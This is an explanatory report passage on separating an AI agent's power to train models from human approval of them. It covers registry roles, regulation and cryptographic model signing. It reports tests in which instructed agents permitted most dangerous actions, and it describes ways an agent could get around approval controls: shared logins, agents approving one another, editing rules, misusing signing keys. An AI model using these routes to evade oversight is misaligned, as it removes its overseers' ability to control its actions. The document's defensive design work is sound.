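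The assessments do much less to check the approval itself. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter author thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also argues that they fall short of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The pilots are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to.

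OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the first assessment with about eight weeks of work in early 2027. This would include information on how test results inform release decisions, so Transluce could compare what the tests found with what OpenAI decided. For now, outsiders mostly have OpenAI's description of its process and the decisions it chooses to announce.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final determination about a model's risks and safeguards. Before deploying the model, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year gave the decision on a dangerous model's safety case to a corporate governance body. Two officers or a committee may catch an error that one person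 would miss, but all of these approvers belonged to the company that built the model.

### Effective challenge in banks

Companies in regulated industries have less freedom to choose their own rules. But requiring an accountable person still allows automatic approval, because a manager can answer for the whole process. To prevent automatic approval, a rule would have to require a person to examine the model, or to make or sign the decision.

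US bank supervisors took a position close to such a rule in SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk that preceded SR 26-2. Its central idea is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get appropriate changes made. Under the guidance, validators should generally be people who did not develop the model, do not use it, and have no stake in whether it passes.

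The guidance ties effective challenge to incentives, competence and influence, and an approver with the formal power to refuse a model can still lack any of these. The lender's approvers need a reason to look for faults, which they may lack if their bonuses depend on new models going live. They have to understand credit models well enough to find them. They also need enough authority and support from senior managers for the lending team to act on what they say.

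OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a useful comparison, though this guidance does not cover it. Its members may well be competent, and they receive far more evidence than the lender's approvers do. They are less independent, because the leaders they advise appoint them, and their influence depends on whether the CEO listens. The board can reverse a decision, but OpenAI's framework does not require the board or its committee to examine each model before release.

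SR 11-7 was written when supervisors could assume that validators were people. It does not explicitly ban AI validators, and banks have long used software to run tests. An AI reviewer could supply some of the technical competence it requires, but it is harder to see how one could meet the requirements on incentives and influence, which concern careers, pay and standing within a company. SR 11-7 is also guidance that supervisors apply when they examine a bank, and it does not technically block any particular model.

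### A signature that belongs to one individual

US rules for drug and medical device companies go further on signing. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will accept electronic records and signatures in place of paper. Each electronic signature must be unique to one individual and may not be reused by or reassigned to anyone else. The company must first verify that individual's identity. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship.

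An AI agent could not hold a signature under Part 11, because the rule defines an electronic signature as one that an individual adopts as the legally binding equivalent of a handwritten signature. An employee could not let the agent sign with the employee's username and password either, because only the genuine owner may use a signature of that type. Companies must also have written policies that hold people accountable for actions taken under their signatures.

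If a device maker needed a signed approval for a new diagnostic model, the agent that trained the model could prepare the whole file but, under Part 11, could not sign it. Of these rules, Part 11 comes closest to banning AI approval. But its reach is limited, because other FDA requirements determine which records need a signature, and the agency can authorise some changes to a device's model in advance. The signer could also accept the agent's recommendation without examining the evidence.

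Signing a record under Part 11 also differs from signing a model. A Part 11 signature can consist of a username and password, and it applies to a record, such as a validation report, not to the model's files. A company could have a valid signature on the report and still activate the wrong version of the model.

### The European Union and California

The EU's AI Act will require the company that develops a high-risk AI system to draw up a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. Most systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The declaration must carry a signature and the signer's name and function. If the invented lender developed its credit models in Europe, a person would therefore have to sign this declaration once the requirement takes effect.

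That person would not necessarily sign for every new version. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the company planned and documented in its first assessment do not count as substantial. An agent might retrain a credit model many times under one declaration if it stayed within those planned changes. The law would require a named signatory for the system as a whole and let the company decide who approves each version.

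The Act also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems while they are in use, and to override or stop them. This helps when an approved model goes wrong, but it is separate from deciding whether to activate the model. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent rule requiring human approval of each new version of a model.

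Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models decide whether the remaining systemic risk is acceptable and assign responsibility for managing it. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further measures reduce it enough. It documents why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company's EU subsidiary, oversees systemic risk there.

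Recording the conditions under which an approval might fail is useful. For example, a certification for credit scoring could include a condition that it no longer holds if unemployment doubles. OpenAI has committed to deciding at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. But the document describes models that "may be approved" without naming who approves them, and relies on the older framework for that part of the process.

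California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. Among other things, the framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers. Covering internal use matters because research agents can have serious effects without ever reaching a customer. But the law lets the developer choose its own approver and does not require a cryptographic signature on the model.

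The main effect is that the state can enforce a company's own promises. If a developer's published framework requires the CEO to decide on a release, releasing a model without that decision could become a legal matter. A vague framework gives the state less to enforce. California has other ways to act against developers. ITPro reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and they concern the company's control of its models, which is a broader issue than who approved their release.

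The table compares the rules by who may produce a candidate model, who approves it and what enforces that decision. In the legal entries, the last column lists what the rule leaves for the company to decide.

| Organisation or rule | Who may generate | Who approves | How it is enforced | Undisclosed or left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 statement | People and agents | "People" | No mechanism given | Which people, and whether the practice will continue |
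| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No limit on AI involvement | The CEO or a designated person, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Company policy, access controls and possible reversal by the board | Who the designee is, who approves minor variants, and any use of signing keys |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | No limit on AI involvement | Refers to the *Preparedness Framework* | Company controls, with legal duties in California and the EU | Whether activation needs more than one approver, and any use of signing keys |
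| US bank guidance SR 11-7 (2011) | No limit on AI involvement | Validation by people independent of development and use | Bank supervisors' examinations | How far software may carry out the validation |
| FDA rule, 21 CFR Part 11 | Outside the rule's scope | An individual signs where another FDA rule requires it | Identity checks, signature controls and FDA inspections | How closely the signer examines the evidence |
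| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No limit on AI involvement | A named person signs the declaration of conformity | National authorities and fines | Who approves each version within planned changes |
| California's frontier AI law | No limit on AI involvement | The developer chooses | Published framework and action by the attorney general | The approver's identity and any use of signing keys |

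## How are the rights to generate and to approve kept apart?

The invented lender's analyst cannot rely on instructing the agent never to activate a credit model without approval. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge 150 proposed computer operations five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous ones. This is a strict count, because Jing treated a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an unsupervised agent might grant its own request. The models were also inconsistent. The five runs of a case agreed only 49 to 71% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

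The lender therefore needs a technical bar, which it can build from accounts, roles and the model registry.

### Accounts, roles and registry states

The lender starts by giving every running copy of an agent its own account. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) proposes controls for AI agents that handle money, including a record of each agent's lasting identifier, its purpose, the areas it may work in, whether it is still in use, and a named person who answers for it. For the lender's agent, that person is the analyst. If two agents shared an account, the lender could not tell from the logs which one had trained a faulty model, and could not shut one out without stopping the other.

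The agent's account can read training data, run experiments, create draft entries in the model registry and submit them for review. It cannot approve entries, change the service that runs live models or edit its own permissions. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, applies this principle, called least privilege, to software processes as well as to people.

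The lender's two reviewers hold the approver role. They can approve or reject a submitted version but cannot change its files, because a reviewer who fixes a model has helped make it.

Finally, a deployment service holds the only account that can change which model the live applications use. Operations staff give it a version number, and it refuses any version without a current approval. It must also check the signature to confirm that it is loading the same files the approver examined. The lender must block any other way to change the live model, such as copying one straight onto the servers, because that would bypass these checks.

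The registry gives each version one of six states: draft, submitted, approved, active, rejected or revoked. The table shows who may move a version from one state to another.

| Change of state | Who may cause it | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| New entry → draft | The agent or a data scientist | The account writes only to its own drafts |
| Draft → submitted | The version's author | The files and test report are complete; the registry then locks them |
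| Submitted → approved | An approver | The approver is a person and not an author of this version |
| Submitted → rejected | An approver, or an author who withdraws the version | The entry includes a reason |
| Approved → active | Operations staff, through the deployment service | The approval is current, covers this use and matches these exact files |
| Active → approved (rollback) | The on-call engineer | The replacement has been active before and still has its approval |
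| Approved or active → revoked | An approver or the head of model risk | If the version is active, a replacement or manual process is ready |

Rejected and revoked are final states, so a corrected model has to enter the registry as a new draft.

Suppose the agent's 118th candidate of the week ranks third in its tests. The agent submits it, and the registry locks the files and lists both the agent and the analyst as authors. The next day the agent finds that its code misread the incomes of people paid weekly. It can't replace the locked files, so it withdraws version 118, trains a corrected model and submits that as version 201.

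The analyst tries to approve version 201, but the registry blocks the approval because the analyst is one of its authors. An approver examines version 201 and approves it for unsecured personal loans only. An operations engineer then activates it for 5% of applications. Two nights later it begins rejecting nearly everyone who has recently changed jobs. The on-call engineer restores the previous model, which requires no new approval, and version 201 returns to the approved state. In the morning an approver revokes version 201 so that nobody can activate it again.

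### The approver must not be an author

Roles alone would not have stopped the analyst if the analyst had also been an approver. The registry therefore needs a rule that compares the people and programs involved in each version. Security engineers call any person or program with an account a principal. For a principal p and a version v, the basic rule is:

p may approve v only if p ≠ author(v)

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to the documents that organisations give AI agents to read. Each document is either a draft or published, and agents receive only the published ones. People can be a Viewer, Editor or Reviewer for a single document, a folder, a subject tag or the whole collection. A Reviewer can publish a draft, but not a version they wrote.

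ContextNest enforces the rule in its API, the interface through which programs ask to change a document's status, so a request that breaks the rule fails whichever program sends it. Hiding the "approve" button on the author's screen would stop a person who relies on that screen, but not an agent that sends its request directly to the API. A faulty or altered app might also show the button anyway.

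This protection works only where every change of status has to go through the API. A ContextNest collection is a folder of files, and anyone with write permission can edit them directly. The version history can reveal such tampering afterwards but doesn't prevent it. The approval rule is also off by default, so an author can publish alone until someone turns it on in the settings. The paper's experiments test which documents agents retrieve, not how well the approval rule works.

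ContextNest also records only one author per version, which means a co-author with the Reviewer role could approve it. The lender needs a set of authors, A(v), that contains the agent, the person who launched it and anyone else who shaped the version. Its rule becomes:

p may approve v only if p is a person, p holds the approver role for v, and p ∉ A(v)

The code-hosting company GitHub already treats the person who launches an agent this way. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks Copilot, the company's coding agent, for a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) can approve it. But if the project requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count that person's approval toward the required number, so someone else has to approve the change before it can go in.

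Deciding whom to include in A(v) takes judgement. If it included everyone who handled the training data, a small lender might have nobody left to approve anything. A workable limit is to include anyone whose choices the approver has to assess, such as the person who wrote the tests or defined "behind on a loan". If the agent starts a second agent to help it, the second agent's work should be attributed to the same authors.

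### EvoTrainer and Amazon's registry

*EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improves language models through a series of training experiments. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, examines each run, works out what went wrong, writes new diagnostic tools and drafts the next run. A person approves the launch. The agent then recommends which version to promote as the starting point for the next round and which to drop, and a person confirms.

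Requiring human approval did not prevent useful work. The trained model scored 38.2% on 77 software-engineering tasks it had not seen in training, compared with 33.8% for the best training setup the same team had designed by hand. The test was small, used a single random seed, and did not measure how carefully people checked the agent's recommendations.

In EvoTrainer, people confirm which versions to keep and which to drop, whereas nobody sees the candidates that the lender's agent discards. But promoting a version in EvoTrainer only makes it the basis for further training, and activating it for users would be a separate decision.

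Commercial registries provide much of what the lender needs, but the customer has to set it up. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* documents the registry in SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for building and running models. A new version can have the status "PendingManualApproval" until someone changes it to "Approved" or "Rejected". In Amazon's project templates, changing the status to "Approved" starts deployment. Certifying a model therefore also activates it, and anyone who can edit the status can put a model into service.

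AWS's *Register a model version in the SageMaker AI model registry* describes either a data scientist or the operations team changing a model's approval status. AWS also explains how to write code that sets the status from a model's test score, so "Approved" in this registry need not mean that a person reviewed the model. Only the permissions around the status field can keep a model's author from approving the model.

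AWS's *Staging Construct for your Model Lifecycle* describes a finer set of stages, with separate permissions for each role and a history of every change. In AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples*, a data scientist can approve a model for development and request its move to quality assurance (QA). A QA specialist can approve or reject it at the QA stage and request its move to production. The lead engineer approves or rejects it for production.

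This is close to the lender's scheme, but the sample permissions depend on a person's role and the model's stage, not on who made the version, so a lead engineer who trained a model could also approve it for production. The samples also restrict only the lifecycle stage. The approval status that can start deployment is a separate field, so an administrator also has to check who can change it.

A smaller problem is that AWS calls one stage "QA" in the samples' explanation and "Staging" in their code, so an administrator who copied the code would grant permissions for a different stage from the one described. The lender should log in as each role and attempt every forbidden change before relying on the permissions.

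The separation-of-duties control in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to identify the duties that different people must perform and set access permissions to match. The dual-authorisation control is stricter, because two authorised people must approve a command before it runs. The lender could require one approver for a minor update and two for a model that decides its largest loans. NIST lets the organisation choose which duties and commands these controls cover, so an organisation could adopt both without applying them to model activation.

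NIST is preparing AI versions of its controls and plans to cover single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. It released an outline for discussion in January 2026, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST renamed the project that October after an executive order changed the federal government's term for AI.

### A measured test of separated roles

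Jing found that instructions alone did not constrain agents, then built and tested a system that separates an agent from the power to act. A planner drafts an action, and a gate allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. If nobody answers a referral within a fixed time, the system refuses the action. An executor carries out only actions that have passed the gate, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards. Each approval works only once, and only for the exact file contents that the gate checked.

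Jing tested the system with 117 attempts to slip a forbidden action past the checks. With no barrier, 98.3% succeeded, compared with 30.8% when all four roles were in place. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which limits what any program can reach, cut this to 7.7%, or nine attempts. This gives the lender a strong reason to restrict the agent's access to the live servers themselves rather than rely on the registry's decisions being correct.

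The final system also blocked six of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The gate had refused none of the six, but it allowed work in some places where the sandbox did not, so the agent received permission and then could not proceed. The lender would have the same problem if its registry allowed the agent to save a draft but the storage system refused the file.

A separate set of 31 tests involved changing an approved item before it ran, or forging or reusing an approval. The system blocked 61.3% of these at first, and 90.3% after Jing made the executor check the file again just before running it. For the lender, this supports checking the files at activation as well as at approval, in case someone swaps them in between.

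Jing found four faults in the system by running tests rather than by reviewing the design. One fault made about 31% of log entries disappear when eight programs wrote to the log at once, and Jing fixed it by making the programs take turns. In the same way, a lender with many agents could lose its record of who approved a model.

Much of the evidence for the 7.7% comes from a simulation of how the sandbox behaves, so the figure should not be read as the failure rate of a real deployment. When Jing ran real attempts, five of the 66 that could test the sandbox had an effect, a similar rate, but these were not the five the simulation had predicted. Jing worked alone on one Windows computer, wrote the benchmark and left out colluding agents. The tests covered files and system commands, so they support the general order of the results more than any particular figure for model approval.

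A prototype by Gong and colleagues did better, accepting none of 36 unauthorised financial actions. An agent with direct access carried out all 36, and a version with checks in the agent's own software let 20 through. However, the tests used fixed cases without a live language model, and Gong and colleagues say that perfect scores are expected when a check is mandatory. The result shows that the code enforces its rules, but it is little evidence of how well the system would resist an agent looking for gaps.

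### Shared logins

The author rule compares accounts, so it fails when an author and an approver use the same one. This can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. If an approver uses an AI assistant in their browser, the assistant can press "approve" while logged in as the approver, and the registry will record a human decision.

Default permissions can cause the same failure. AWS provides a ready-made policy that grants access to all the registry's features and attaches to the account that jobs run under. If the lender's agent used that account, it could probably both register a model and approve it.

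The remedy is to give every agent and person a separate account with narrow permissions, and to require fresh proof that the approver is present for each approval. A physical security key that the approver has to touch would work, provided the agent cannot operate it. NIST advises organisations to weigh the loss of accountability before they permit any shared account, but the lender should not permit shared accounts for approvals at all.

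### Administrators who can change the rules

An administrator can get around the rule by adding themselves to the approvers or by turning the rule off. For example, when Copilot changes a project's code on GitHub, automated workflows normally don't run until a person approves them, because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets a project's administrator remove this step to get test results faster. No single employee should be able to make the same choice for the lender's credit models, though it may be sensible for a small project.

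The lender can require two people to approve any change to its roles or approval rules, and alert the head of model risk to each change. NIST's controls include monitoring changes to privileged roles. They also keep staff who manage access from managing audit records, so that administrators who grant themselves a new power cannot erase the evidence. A short delay before new approvers can act would give others time to object.

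Organisations often store approval rules in the same project as their code, where a coding agent may be able to edit them. GitHub warns reviewers to look especially closely at changes to the files that define workflows. The lender should keep its approval rules somewhere the agent cannot edit.

### Agents that approve one another

Jing quotes an industry analysis warning that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". For example, the lender's analyst could launch one agent to train a model and another to review it. The two agents have different accounts, so the basic rule p ≠ author(v) would allow the second to approve the first one's model, even though the analyst controls both.

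Software teams already face this question. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can count toward the number of approvals a project requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If someone changes the code after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses, as a person's would. The announcement doesn't specify whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot wrote.

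The lender's stricter rule prevents this because only a person can approve. An agent can still review a model and give its findings to the approver. An organisation that lets software approve minor changes should at least trace both agents to the people responsible for them, and refuse the approval if the same person is responsible for both. The owner records that Gong and colleagues propose would make this check possible.

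Tracing owners won't stop two analysts from routinely approving each other's models as a favour. NIST suggests rotating dual-authorisation duties to reduce collusion, but a lender with only two approvers can hardly rotate them.

### Emergencies and rollback

If a live model starts rejecting every applicant at three in the morning, the on-call engineer may be the only person available. The engineer should be able to turn the model off or restore an earlier version without a second person. The lender's rules allow this if the earlier version has been active before and nobody has withdrawn its approval. They don't let the engineer activate a model for the first time, because a new model could cause a worse failure.

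Automatic rollback needs the same restriction. In Amazon's templates, changing a version from "Approved" to "Rejected" deploys the latest version still marked "Approved". The lender may have approved that version but never activated it, so an engineer who meant only to withdraw a bad model could put an untried one into service. The deployment service should therefore keep its own record of the last version that worked and return to that.

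Sometimes no earlier version works, for instance if a change in the format of applicants' bank records breaks all of them. NIST provides for an audited override, which lets particular roles bypass a control under conditions the organisation set beforehand. Gong and colleagues likewise call for a manual route, with documentation of who can authorise it and what evidence they must keep, so that staff don't invent one during an outage. The lender's first choice could be to have loan officers decide applications by hand.

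An organisation that has to activate an unapproved fix could require two people to agree, limit the activation to 24 hours and have an approver examine the model the next working day. The agent should have no access to the emergency account, because otherwise an outage would be enough to let it activate its own model. NIST cautions that dual authorisation can be risky when safety requires an immediate response, so the second person's agreement should be required only to activate the new model, not to switch off a harmful one.

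## What does a signature on a model prove, and how is it enforced?

The lender's deployment service blocks any version without a current approval. But the registry records approvals by version number, and someone with access to the storage could replace the files without changing the number. A cryptographic signature lets the service check that it is loading the files the approver accepted.

### Hashes, manifests and keys

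Suppose the agent submits version 305, which contains a file of parameters, a list of the model's inputs and a settings file. One line of the settings file makes the lender's software reject anyone whose estimated risk of missing payments is above 0.2.

The signing program computes a hash of each file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length (256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. The program lists every file's name and hash in a manifest. It then uses a private key, a secret number, to compute a signature from the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can check this signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

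To verify the model, the deployment service checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest's list. If an intruder changes the 2 in "0.2" to a 9, only one byte differs, but the lender would now accept applicants with a 90% risk of falling behind. Verification fails because the hash of the settings file no longer matches the manifest. If the intruder also puts the new hash in the manifest, the signature no longer matches, and creating a valid one requires the private key.

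An intruder could instead look for a harmful file with the same hash as the approved one, but this would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by brute force. An agent that wrote the model could prepare many files and look for a harmless one and a harmful one with the same hash. This would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still far more than any computer could make.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has standardised this method for models. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the signature is a separate file that covers the whole manifest, so publishers don't have to alter or repackage the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows that verification of a signed IBM Granite language model fails after someone deletes the model's configuration file.

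*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signed manifest for all of a model's files. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because someone could combine the parameters of version 305 with the settings of version 290 and every signature would still pass. The paper also suggests computing a single hash from the manifest, so that other documents can refer to the exact model.

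### Tying an approval to a model

CoSAI recommends that people and systems make claims about a model in signed attestations, such as "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". Anyone relying on the claim first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature. If A turns out to have signed something false, they can stop trusting A's other claims.

The lender's approval can be an attestation with these entries:

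| Entry | For version 305 | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest hash | The hash of version 305's manifest | Using the approval for other files |
| Report hash | The hash of the evaluation report | Replacing the report later |
| Permitted use | Unsecured personal loans | Using the model for mortgages |
| Approver | The approver's name and role | Uncertainty about who accepted it |
| Expiry date | Six months after approval | Using old evidence indefinitely |

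The approver signs all five entries together, so changing any of them invalidates the signature. The deployment service still has to enforce the entries. A mortgage system could load version 305 with a valid signature if it never compared the permitted use with its own purpose.

The standard tools don't yet provide such an approval record. Maruseac and colleagues describe support for custom entries as a future addition. The lender would have to define its own format and write the code that checks the use and the expiry date.

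### The build key and the approval key

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, proposes in *Taming the Wild West of ML* that training software automatically sign a trained model when a developer's code saves it. CoSAI also recommends signing early, because a malicious insider could alter a model between training and publication.

This kind of signature supports the claim that the lender's build system produced these files. It can come with a detailed record of how they were made. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes SLSA, a framework for recording how software was made. SLSA records include the build system's identity, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components it used. A build system can record all of this without any evaluation of the model's quality.

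An AI pipeline may therefore hold the build key, though the key is safer in a build service that the agent can call but not alter. An agent with direct access to the key could sign a model it had trained elsewhere, making the record of origin false.

The approval key supports a different claim, that a person with the authority to refuse the model has accepted it for a stated use. If the pipeline also held this key, the deployment service could not distinguish a model that an approver had accepted from one that the agent had passed by itself. The service should require both signatures and identify whose key made each one, because all 200 of the week's candidates would qualify if it accepted any model "signed by the lender".

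Even a long chain of signatures can leave out the approver. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed records for the training data, the parameters, any compressed copy, the deployment and each output. Every record contains the hash of the one before it, so an investigator could trace a loan rejection letter back to the model that produced it and the data used to train that model. But none of the records names a human approver, so the chain could be valid for a model that nobody had approved. The lender could fix this by adding its approval to the chain and requiring the deployment record to contain the approval's hash.

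Sharif's document is an individual's draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not an IETF standard, and its first version expired on 2 October 2026.

### Keeping the approval key safe

If an approver's private key is a file on a laptop, anyone who copies the file can approve models. A hardware security module reduces this risk. It is a dedicated device that stores the key and signs with it internally, without releasing it. Sharif's proposal would keep an organisation's most important key in such a device for years and use it only to authorise shorter-lived keys.

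The hardware prevents the key from being copied but not necessarily from being misused. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for a program that implements the OpenSSF standard, explains how to sign with these devices, with the PIN either included in the signing command or stored in a file. An agent that could read the file and access the device could request signatures without seeing the key, unless the device also required the approver to touch it.

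In Sigstore's preferred method, the approver logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to the approver's verified identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The approver therefore has no permanent key that could be stolen, but anyone who takes over the approver's login can obtain a new certificate.

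Automated systems can use the same method under their own identities. A certificate for GitHub's automation service, for instance, contains the address of the workflow that requested it. The lender's deployment service can therefore accept approvals from its named approvers and reject any from a workflow.

For its most important models, the lender could require signatures from several people. A k-of-n scheme requires signatures from any k of n authorised signers, such as two of three approvers. The lender has only two approvers, so it would need to train a third. Each signer would sign the same approval with their own key, and the deployment service would count the valid signatures from different people. Some cryptographic schemes instead split one key into shares, so that two approvers together can produce a single signature.

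If an attacker has an independent probability p of taking over each approver's key, the probability of taking over at least two of three is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

When p is 5%, this comes to about 0.7%. The scheme also lets the lender approve models when one approver is absent. If each approver is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of the three are available 97.2% of the time. If the lender had two approvers and required both, it could approve models only 81% of the time.

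Requiring two signatures helps less if one attack can reach all the keys, for example because the approvers use the same login provider. It also doesn't guarantee that both approvers examined the model, since the second may sign because the first one did.

### Refusing to load an unapproved model

A signature only restricts the agent if something refuses to run a model without one. Before loading version 305, the deployment service should:

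1. Check the build signature and the required number of approval signatures against its lists of trusted keys.
2. Hash the files and compare them with the signed manifest.
3. Check the permitted use and expiry date, and confirm that nobody has withdrawn the approval.
4. Load the model only if every check succeeds.

CoSAI recommends verifying a model as close as possible to its use, ideally just before the computer loads it from disk into memory. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes how an earlier check can miss the model files. Existing tools for Kubernetes, which is software for managing applications across many computers, can check the signature on packaged software before it starts. However, KServe, an open-source system that runs models on Kubernetes, often downloads the model files from ordinary storage after that check. Kliukovkin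 proposes putting the check in the component that downloads the files.

Under Kliukovkin's proposal, the model would not start if its signature was missing, the trusted keys were unreachable or the checking program crashed. Security engineers call this failing closed. Without it, an attacker who controls the storage could avoid the check by deleting the signature. A more lenient mode would start the model and issue a warning, but Kliukovkin regards this as a temporary step for organisations introducing signatures, with no security value of its own.

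Failing closed also lets an attacker stop a model from starting by damaging its files. Kliukovkin accepts this risk. The lender could limit the disruption by keeping the current model running until the new one has passed every check.

Hashing very large models takes time, but most of the delay is avoidable. On Kliukovkin's test machine, downloading a 140-gigabyte model took about 37 minutes. Hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing them afterwards added 53%, or nearly 20 minutes. He did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself. Most credit models are so small that hashing them takes seconds.

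A valid signature may also belong to the wrong model. An attacker who controls the storage could substitute an old version that the lender once signed, perhaps one with a known fault. Kliukovkin's proposal would make the service check the model's name and, where available, its version, but he leaves open how to check that a signed version is recent enough. The lender's expiry dates and list of withdrawn approvals would remove much of this risk while still letting the on-call engineer restore a previous version.

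Files can also change after the check. Another program running alongside the model might be able to alter them, and KServe does not run the download step again when only the model server restarts. Making the files read-only for the server reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Kliukovkin also assumes that attackers cannot edit the service's settings. If the lender's agent could add a key to the list of approvers, it could sign its own models and they would pass every check.

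### Public logs and revocation

Sigstore records each model signing in a public log whose entries cannot be removed, so an insider who signs a model in the company's name leaves a record. The log entry also lets others verify the signature after the short-lived certificate has expired, because it shows that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

Checking a log can reveal misuse but cannot prevent it. Sigstore advises signers to watch for unexpected uses of their identity, but its monitoring tool was still in development in October 2025. The lender could alert each approver whenever their identity is used to sign something. The lender might prefer a private log, which Sigstore also supports, to avoid publishing its approvers' names and the timing of its releases. Its own administrators would then control the log, so an outside auditor should receive regular copies.

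Withdrawing an approval takes a separate mechanism, because the old signature still passes its check. The lender needs a signed list of revoked approvals, which the deployment service checks before loading a model and at regular intervals afterwards. Without the later checks, a model already in memory would keep scoring applicants after an approver had withdrawn approval. If the list becomes unreachable, the service could refuse new activations at once but let the current model run for a few more hours. If a revocation never reaches the service, the expiry date still limits how long the model can run.

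A stolen key is harder to deal with than a bad model. For keys that sign a model's outputs, Sharif proposes immediately removing a compromised key from the public list, publishing a signed notice, and requiring recipients to reject everything signed with that key. If the lender applied this rule to approval keys, a theft yesterday would invalidate approvals the key's owner gave months ago. A reliable log of signing times would let the lender keep the earlier approvals and re-examine only those given since the theft.

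### Who signs models today

Some large publishers have adopted model signing, mostly to prove where their models came from. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model in its NGC catalogue just before publishing it. IBM also signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

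These signatures would not satisfy the lender's approval rule. NVIDIA's users check models against a company certificate, and IBM's users check that the signer was "granite.preview@ibm.com", which looks like a product address. A valid signature shows that the company released the files, but it doesn't identify the person who decided they were ready. Kaggle's automatic signatures involve no separate decision.

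Checking signatures is less developed than making them. Kliukovkin found that signature checks still had to be enforced manually when models were downloaded for use. Red Hat distributes a tool that verifies models before selected applications start, but the tool doesn't control KServe's downloads. Kliukovkin's proposal was still under community review, and he had measured the speed of hashing but not how well the design withstands attacks.

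CoSAI sets out three levels of maturity. Organisations first protect a model's files, then link its signature to those of the models it came from, and then add detailed attestations that software can check against their policies. The lender's approval record belongs at the third level, while the NVIDIA and IBM signatures mainly provide the protection of the first. CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF standard for all three levels, but this recommendation is not independent, because Maruseac edited CoSAI's paper and leads the OpenSSF signing project.

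### Changes outside the signed files

A model's behaviour depends on more than its parameters. Suppose the lender also uses a language model to explain rejections to applicants. The model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation, may be stored in a database that the manifest doesn't cover. Someone could add an instruction never to mention the right to appeal, and the model's signature would remain valid.

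The same can happen with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters loaded on top of a model to change its behaviour. Routing rules decide which model handles each request. If an engineer edits a rule so that mortgage applications go to version 305, the lender will use that model outside its certification without changing the model's files.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that publishers often sign the parameters but leave templates and settings open to later changes. The attack it studied exploits this gap, and fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the user verifies the signature when running the model. The lender could list the hashes of the model, system prompt, adapters and routing rules in a release manifest and have the approver sign it. Every prompt edit would then need a new signature, which would add to the approvers' work but also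 bring the edits to their attention.

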